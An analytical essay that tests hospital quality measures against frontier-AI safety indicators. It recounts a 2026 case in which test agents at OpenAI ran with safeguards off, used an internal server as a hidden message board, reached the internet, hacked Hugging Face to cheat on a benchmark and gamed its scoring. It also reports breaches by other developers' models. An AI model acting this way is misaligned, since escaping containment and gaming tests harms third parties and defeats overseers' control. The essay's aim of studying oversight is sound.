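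Hospitals' published treatment times can make care look faster than it is for most patients. CMS leaves some patients out of the calculation, including those who transfer from another hospital and those whose delay had a documented cause outside the hospital's control. Cleveland Clinic's *CMS Algorithm for Public Reporting of Door-to-Balloon Time Inflates Hospital Performance* reports that these rules excluded 1,064 of the clinic's 1,272 patients, or 84%, from 2011 to 2016. Staff treated 93% of the included patients on time but only 70% of the excluded ones, or about 74% overall. The clinic receives unusually many transfers, so the effect is smaller elsewhere. At three Massachusetts hospitals, the rules excluded 28% of patients.

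### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity aloud and counting the sponges before closing the wound. Alex Haynes and colleagues tested it at eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%, even though teams did not complete every item. The newsletter suggests the checklist may have helped by changing the culture of the operating theatre.

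The study compared each hospital with itself before and after, so the effects of anything else that improved at the same time would have looked like effects of the checklist. The gains were also uneven. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* collects figures from 25 checklist studies. In those figures, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5% at the Philippine hospital and from 12.4% to 8.0% at the English one. Deaths at the English hospital did not fall significantly.

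Haugen, Søfteland and Almeland (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization checklist on patient outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals. All the surgical departments adopted the checklist, but in random order, so some were using it while others had not yet started. A general improvement in surgery would therefore have shown up in both groups. Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4%. Deaths also fell overall, but not by a statistically significant amount.

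After Ontario pressed all its hospitals to adopt the surgical safety checklist, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before each hospital's adoption with those in the three months after. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 100,000 operations in each period, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

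The Ontario data rule out a benefit as large as the one in Haynes's eight-hospital study, which had suggested that deaths nearly halved. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, so a modest benefit is still possible. In Longwoods, a Canadian health-policy publication, people who had helped hospitals introduce the checklist called the Ontario study's methodology troubling and feared that the study would do patients a disservice. Other critics thought three months was too short for teams to change how they work. The study also took its outcomes from administrative records, which miss many minor complications. That may be why Ontario's complication rate was less than a fifth of Norway's before either adopted the checklist.

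The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) reports that Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety researcher who wrote the editorial published with the study, doubted these figures. A nurse can tick a box after the surgeon has ignored the question. If the records overstated how much had changed in the operating theatre, they would have hidden the reason for the disappointing result.

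In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019), the Norwegian researchers Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues examined how thoroughly teams had used the checklist's three parts, which are completed before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. Where teams completed all three, surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%, and more patients got their antibiotics before the operation started. The antibiotic result offers a plausible explanation of how the checklist could reduce infections, which a count of completed forms alone does not.

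### The SEP-1 sepsis measure

Doctors agree that serious cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, need prompt treatment, but they disagree about SEP-1, the measure that CMS introduced in October 2015 to enforce it. Within three hours of recognising severe sepsis, staff must take blood cultures, give antibiotics and measure lactate, a blood chemical that indicates how badly the body is coping. Some patients must also get a set volume of fluid, and further steps are due within six hours. A hospital passes for a patient only if staff complete every step that applies.

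Supporters of the measure rely mainly on a 2022 study by Sean Townsend and colleagues, who matched Medicare patients whose care met it with similar patients whose care did not. Within 30 days, 21.8% of patients whose care met the measure had died, compared with 27.5% of the others. If meeting the measure caused that gap, giving the full set of treatments would save one life for about every 18 patients, which would be a very large effect.

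Chanu Rhee, a Harvard physician, and colleagues argued in 2025 that the gap came from differences among the patients. They reviewed the records of 590 people with sepsis at four hospitals. Patients whose care failed the measure were more likely to be in shock, to have symptoms that made sepsis hard to recognise, or to need an urgent procedure that competed for the staff's time. Of the patients whose care passed, 11.6% died, compared with 18.0% of the others. As Rhee's team adjusted for more of these complications, the difference shrank and then disappeared. With 590 patients, though, the final estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a substantial benefit or substantial harm.

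The better test is whether deaths fell when hospitals began to follow the rules. In an earlier study of 114 hospitals, Rhee and colleagues found that lactate testing among patients with suspected sepsis rose from 55% in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017, but deaths did not change in response to SEP-1. In a 2025 review of 17 studies, James Ford and colleagues found that five of the 12 studies comparing patients by compliance reported a benefit, but only one of the five studies of the measure's introduction did. They judged that no moderate- or high-quality evidence linked SEP-1 to fewer deaths.

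CMS had already decided to include SEP-1 in the scheme that adjusts hospitals' payments according to their results, starting with the 2026 financial year. Hospitals now have a financial reason to raise their SEP-1 scores, although the link between those scores and survival is still disputed.

### When a process measure predicts outcomes

For compliance to track outcomes, the measured step has to affect the outcome, and the effect has to be large enough to notice. Aspirin meets the first requirement. In a trial of 17,187 heart-attack patients published in 1988, aspirin cut the share who died of heart and blood-vessel causes within five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. SEP-1 combines steps backed by good evidence, such as prompt antibiotics for septic shock, and steps with weaker evidence, such as repeated lactate tests. A hospital can therefore fail the measure because it missed a step that made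 no difference to the patient.

A measure also stops distinguishing good hospitals from bad ones when nearly all of them score close to 100%, which is known as a ceiling effect. Suppose one hospital gives aspirin to 90% of its heart-attack patients and another to 99%. If aspirin lowers a patient's risk of death by 2.4 percentage points, the second hospital should have a death rate about 0.2 points lower. If each hospital treats 200 such patients a year and 15% die, the difference is less than half a death a year, while chance alone can move each hospital's total of 30 deaths up or down by ten. Researchers would need more than 400,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably.

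Many hospitals see far fewer than 200 patients. Of the 4,483 that reported heart-attack measures in 2008, *Are AMI Patients with Comorbid Mental Illness More Likely to be Admitted* excluded 1,547, about a third, because they had fewer than 25 eligible patients for each measure. CMS has since withdrawn several measures, including aspirin on arrival, on the grounds that almost all hospitals had reached the top score. Aspirin still matters, since deaths would rise if hospitals stopped giving it, but the score now shows little difference between hospitals.

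Someone other than the person doing the work should observe whether it was done. According to records at a children's hospital in Texas, staff used the surgical checklist in every operation. Researchers who watched 142 operations found that teams never completed all 13 items due before the first cut, and completed about four on average.

Better record-keeping can raise a compliance score without any change in care. *Improving Documentation of Surgical Site Infection Prevention Measures*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found that staff recorded washing out the wound in 7.8% of operations in the first round and 97.9% in the second, after the hospital had introduced a digital tool to improve its records. The paper cautions that such increases do not always mean better adherence to guidelines. An analyst who compared infection rates before and after would probably conclude that washing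 wounds is useless, even though the hospital may have been washing them all along.

Finally, the comparison has to allow for sicker patients receiving different care. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators*, based on a British heart-attack register, found that patients who received nearly all the recommended care had 0.04 times the odds of dying within 30 days compared with those who received none. If 10% of the patients who received none died, only about 0.4% of those who received nearly all of it would have died, a far larger effect than any trial of these drugs has shown. The difference more likely arises because staff cannot complete the recommended care for somebody who dies in the first hour, and may withhold some drugs from people too ill to tolerate them.

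Adjusting for how ill patients are helps only as far as the records describe their illness, as the sepsis studies show. Comparing whole hospitals avoids some of this problem, because an ambulance usually takes a patient to the nearest suitable one. Introducing a step to departments in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did, is better still, because the order is unrelated to how ill the patients are. This has to be done while some departments still work without the step, so a mandate that applies to everyone at once makes it impossible.

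## Whether the indicators track risk in frontier AI

No AI indicator meets all four conditions that hospital scores had to meet to be a useful guide to deaths. The measured step had to make a real difference, hospitals had to vary in how often they took it, someone independent had to check the records, and the comparison had to account for how sick each hospital's patients were.

| Indicator | Does the step reduce harm? | Do readings still vary? | Can outsiders check it? | Do riskier models get different treatment? |
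|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of testing | Plausibly, by an unknown amount | Yes, from three weekdays to about 20 | Partly, from evaluators' logs | Yes, often longer testing |
| Review coverage | Only if reviewers can change the launch | Probably little for flagships, unknown for the rest | No | Yes, a review is more likely |
| Share of updates reviewed | Only if the tests cover the fault | Unknown | No | Yes |
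| Checks before internal use | Plausibly | Unknown | Only evaluators working inside the company | Yes |
| Documentation delay | Indirectly at best | Hardly, since most of the best-known 2026 cards came out on launch day | Yes | Little |
| Overdue safety fixes | Yes, if the fixes work | Unknown | No | Yes, testers look harder for faults |

Nobody has measured how much harm any of these steps prevents. A large trial supported the use of aspirin, but no developer has run a comparable experiment, such as giving some models 10 days of testing and others 40, then comparing the results. Ziosi and colleagues say that the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

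Fixes are the most likely to reduce harm, because a repair that works removes a known danger, while a system card only helps other people look for one. But outsiders can see system cards and can't see most repairs, so the indicator that is easiest to check has the weakest connection to harm. Publishing system cards is also nearly universal, and giving aspirin became useless as a measure for comparing hospitals once almost all of them did it.

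### The week before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use. Agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, largely to cheat on the test. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

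OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier warnings. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. By late May, agents were using the server as a message board and some had reached the internet. An internal team saw examples of both.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents. The on-call staff decided to let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

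A dashboard of the indicators on 7 July, four days before the break-in, would probably have looked like this.

| Indicator | Reading on 7 July | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing before release | None for the main model | OpenAI did not plan to release it |
| Review coverage | Unchanged | A model under test has not launched |
| Documentation delay | None for the main model | It needed no system card |
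| Overdue safety fixes | Good | Staff had dealt with the server fault in two days |
| Share of test activity under production-level monitoring | Poor | The tests ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products |

Of the indicators in the table, only monitoring coverage would have given a warning, and only if OpenAI had counted tests as well as internal deployments. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

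The backlog would have looked healthy because it did not include the most serious fault. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July fault did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' cooperation meant. If the internal team had filed what it saw in late May as a critical fault, that fault would have been open for about six weeks by 7 July, three times the 14-day limit suggested earlier for developers.

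When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that the agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and sent unauthorised messages during a training run that contributed to the main model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training had sometimes rewarded such methods. The frequency of these actions is a measure of the model's behaviour, so it belongs with SaferAI's key risk indicators. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the same search in June might have found much less.

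An outside scorecard gave no warning either. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence up to 3 June, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad evaluations and varied use of outside testers. By 3 June the agents had been leaving each other messages for three weeks, though the institute could hardly have known that. It did give OpenAI only a C overall, and advised the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than afterwards.

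### Breaches during tests at four companies

OpenAI was the first of four developers to report such a breach. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the others:

- On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations. It found this out by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.
- On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company. A misconfiguration during tests by Irregular, a security start-up, had given the model internet access.
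- On 18 September Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

The four companies with breaches are the top four in the Future of Life Institute's overall ranking of nine developers. If four of the nine were picked at random, the chance of getting exactly the top four would be one in 126. On this evidence, better safety practice is associated with more breaches.

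This is probably because these companies test the most capable models for hacking ability, search their records and publish what they find. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which received failing grades, may have had no breaches or may not have looked for them. Anthropic, which also scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks, would have reported fewer breaches if it had reviewed fewer runs.

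All of these breaches happened during tests, so the testing itself created the risk. If each of Anthropic's three breaches came from a single run, the rate was one breach in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company making 1,000 similar runs a day would have a 10% chance of at least one breach in five days and a 35% chance in 20 days. Longer testing would find more flaws, but without better containment it would also give the model more chances to escape.

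The conditions of a test matter as much as the number of days it runs. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Some may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks its surroundings during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

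A company could therefore report its days of testing and the share of those days with full monitoring and no route to the internet. It could also report how many tasks nobody has shown to be solvable. These additional figures would not prove that a test was safe, but the number of days alone does not indicate how dangerous it was.

### Poor readings without a known disaster

Five launches from 2024 and 2025 looked risky by these indicators. METR had a week or less to test o1-preview and GPT-4.5, the system cards for deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks late, and GPT-4.1 never got one. No breach like the one at Hugging Face is publicly known for any of them.

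The lack of a serious incident in five independent launches is weak evidence that the missing steps were unnecessary, because the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 45% per launch, at 95% confidence. The models were also less capable than those of 2026, so they may have been too weak to cause a disaster however badly their developers tested them.

Some harm also takes a long time to become public. A count of public reports in August would have given Google a clean record, because its May breaches were still unknown. The five launches also look harmless only if harm is limited to break-ins and similar disasters. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits, against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm.

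### The number of launches needed

In principle, enough launches would settle whether good readings go with fewer incidents. Suppose that a serious incident follows 10% of launches with poor readings and 5% of those with good ones. A standard formula gives the number of launches needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.05 and p is their average, 0.075. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The study needs about 435 launches in each group. If the industry makes 40 major launches a year, half of them with good readings, collecting the data will take about 22 years.

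| Incident rate, poor readings | Incident rate, good readings | Launches needed in each group | Years at 40 launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 5 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 | 22 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 234 |

The study could detect only a very large effect within a few years. Assuming an even split between the groups is also optimistic. If only one launch in five had poor readings, the study would need about 1,250 launches, which would take 31 years. By the time the data were complete, the models and the tests would have changed greatly.

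Counting every small update would let researchers reach 435 sooner, but it would also lower the rate of serious incidents, because most small updates cannot cause one. That would move the study towards the bottom row of the table.

Developers also tend to test riskier models for longer, a difficulty that more data would not remove. In the following invented example, long testing halves the risk for both riskier and less risky models.

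| | Short testing | Long testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 900 launches, 4% with an incident | 100 launches, 2% with an incident |
| Risky models | 100 launches, 20% with an incident | 900 launches, 10% with an incident |
| All incidents | 56 in 1,000 | 92 in 1,000 |

Launches with long testing have a higher incident rate than other launches, 9.2% against 5.6%, even though the testing works. Hospital researchers can adjust for how ill each patient was on arrival. AI researchers would have to adjust for how dangerous each model was before testing, but the main evidence of that danger comes from the tests themselves. A model tested for three days may look ordinary because testers didn't have enough time to find out what it could do.

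### Skipped steps and empty ones

Supporters of the indicators can accept all of this and still argue that a skipped step is informative, because a test that never took place cannot have found anything. Suppose that careful developers skip 5% of required steps, careless ones skip 40%, and one developer in five is careless. A single skipped step raises the chance that a developer is careless from 20% to 67%. A completed step lowers it only to 14%, so bad readings deserve more weight than good ones.

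The counts are also easy to collect, since most need only dates that a company's systems already record, and an auditor can compare them with access logs. They can show pressure early, because a company's testing window may shrink for a year before anything goes wrong. A trivial lapse can also lead to the discovery of a more important problem, as when the review that found Anthropic's three-day delay also found weaknesses in its tests.

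The case against the indicators comes largely from research on safety audits. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined 44 major accident reports for statements about what audits could have done but did not. They found nine kinds of failure in four groups. Auditors misjudged how much a threat mattered, or did too little about known problems that were getting worse. People were confused about what an audit was for, and some audits focused on paperwork and neglected critical hazards. The failure that should worry AI companies most is what they call "failing silently", in which auditors miss the threat while praising the organisation's performance.

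In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. For example, staff might run a test that could not have exposed the danger and then feel reassured by the result. Rae and Alexander distinguish this from a safety activity that never took place. The distinction is central to the dispute because process-health indicators can detect a missing activity but count a probatively blind one as complete.

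OpenAI's response of 5 and 6 July arguably fits the definition. Staff closed real weaknesses in the server, but the response also gave OpenAI enough confidence to restart the tests without understanding that the agents had been working together. OpenAI could have completed every step on a checklist for repairing a server and still missed this.

Hutchinson has also examined 327 corrective actions that followed audits. He discussed a weak connection between audits and improvements in physical safety, according to The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research. He answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked whether audits make work safer.

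Supporters fairly reply that the accident study included only organisations that had accidents, so it cannot show how often audits prevented one or whether companies that skip audits do better. Investigators also wrote their reports with hindsight, which made the warning signs much easier to see. The audit failures are a reason to distrust good readings, but supporters already give those less weight than bad ones.

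But critics can answer that if regulators, customers or journalists start to judge companies by skipped steps, a careless company will complete the steps badly instead of skipping them. If it then skips 8% of steps rather than 40%, a skipped step would raise the chance that a developer is careless from 20% to only 29%. The company would be no safer, and the indicator would have lost most of its value.

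That objection is strongest when a company supplies its own figures and nobody checks the work behind them, and weaker when an auditor repeats a random sample of the completed steps. The argument then depends on whether testers find existing faults, which is easier to measure than whether launches cause disasters.

### Escaped and planted flaws

An escaped flaw is one that tests should have caught before release but that users or outsiders found afterward. The escaped-flaw rate is the number of escaped flaws divided by all flaws of that kind found before and after release. If testers found 45 serious jailbreaks before a launch and outsiders found another 15 in the following 90 days, the rate is 25%. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users would count as an escape, since experienced testers had noticed that something was off.

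This measure needs far less data than a count of disasters. A company would need about 150 flaws in each period to detect a fall in the escaped-flaw rate from 25% to 12.5%, with the same power and significance as before. A large developer might find that many in a few launches. The number needed is somewhat higher in practice because flaws in the same model tend to be related.

The rate can also mislead. More people look for flaws in a popular model, so its testers will seem worse. Flaws that nobody has found are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. A company can also lower the rate by ignoring user reports or by ruling that a flaw was outside the scope of its tests. It should therefore set the scope and the follow-up period before launch, and let an outside evaluator decide disputed cases.

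Planting known flaws in a model can help estimate how many real flaws testers have missed. Someone outside the testing team adds flaws to a copy of the model, for instance by training it to misbehave in a particular situation or by weakening one of its safeguards. The testers then examine the copy without knowing what was added. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones. If the real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, the testers have found about 60% of those too, which suggests there are 50 real flaws in total and 20 are still undiscovered.

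With only 20 planted flaws, the estimate is rough. The share found could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which puts the total number of real flaws between 37 and 83. The estimate also depends on how realistic the planted flaws are. Engineers tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already know about, which makes the testers look better than they are. The message board of May 2026, for example, would have been a difficult flaw to invent. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks scored near zero for commitments to identify unknown risks.

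A security team could also stage an alert like the one on 27 June, without telling the people on call, and record how long the alert takes to reach somebody who can stop the test. This would have prepared OpenAI for July better than another week of hacking tasks, because its staff had the evidence but did not put it together. OpenAI's technical report now recommends that organisations keep using AI agents to attack their own systems, to check that the main protections still hold.

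### Repeat testing by a second team

Two teams can estimate the number of undiscovered flaws without planting any if they test the same checkpoint independently. If the first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, with 12 in common, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it has also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is 24 ÷ 0.4, or 60. Together the teams have found 42, so about 18 remain.

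The method assumes that the two teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Real teams use similar techniques and tend to find the same easy flaws, so their findings overlap too much and the estimate of remaining flaws is too low. A company should therefore choose a second team with different methods and treat 18 as closer to a minimum. If the overlap is small, a clean report from the first team on another model deserves much less trust.

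Repeat testing could also avoid the problem that riskier models get more attention. A company could choose launches at random to get an extra ten days of testing from a second team, so that over many launches the models' danger would not distort the comparison. The company would then count the new serious flaws the second teams found. If they almost never found any, the original testing window was probably long enough, provided that the extra testers were good.

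### Reviews of near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI had at least three before the breach: the sightings in late May, the alert on 27 June and the server takeover that staff discovered on 5 July. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. That interval and the share of near misses reviewed by someone outside the testing team would be useful indicators for any developer.

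The outside review of the July incident shows how much the scope matters. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, report on a total of six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They say that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

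Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the May sightings and the 27 June decision to let the test continue, the events that matter most for judging OpenAI's procedures. OpenAI says it is still reviewing these events itself. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the sort of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. The reader suggested that the law should require this for sufficiently serious incidents if companies will not grant it.

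A near-miss review should start with the first sign of trouble and establish who knew about it, which indicators were green at the time and why. Davis-Besse's closed reports on boric acid would have been a good subject for one. Anthropic's search of 141,000 runs was a large review of this sort, and it found breaches that the company had not reported before. A developer could search its old runs again whenever its monitors improve, and publish the share searched and the number of new cases.

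Near misses are also common enough to count. If a company had about 47 in one year and the rate halved the next year, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a similar fall in disasters would take decades. The yearly counts are comparable only if the company's monitoring and its staff's readiness to report stay the same.
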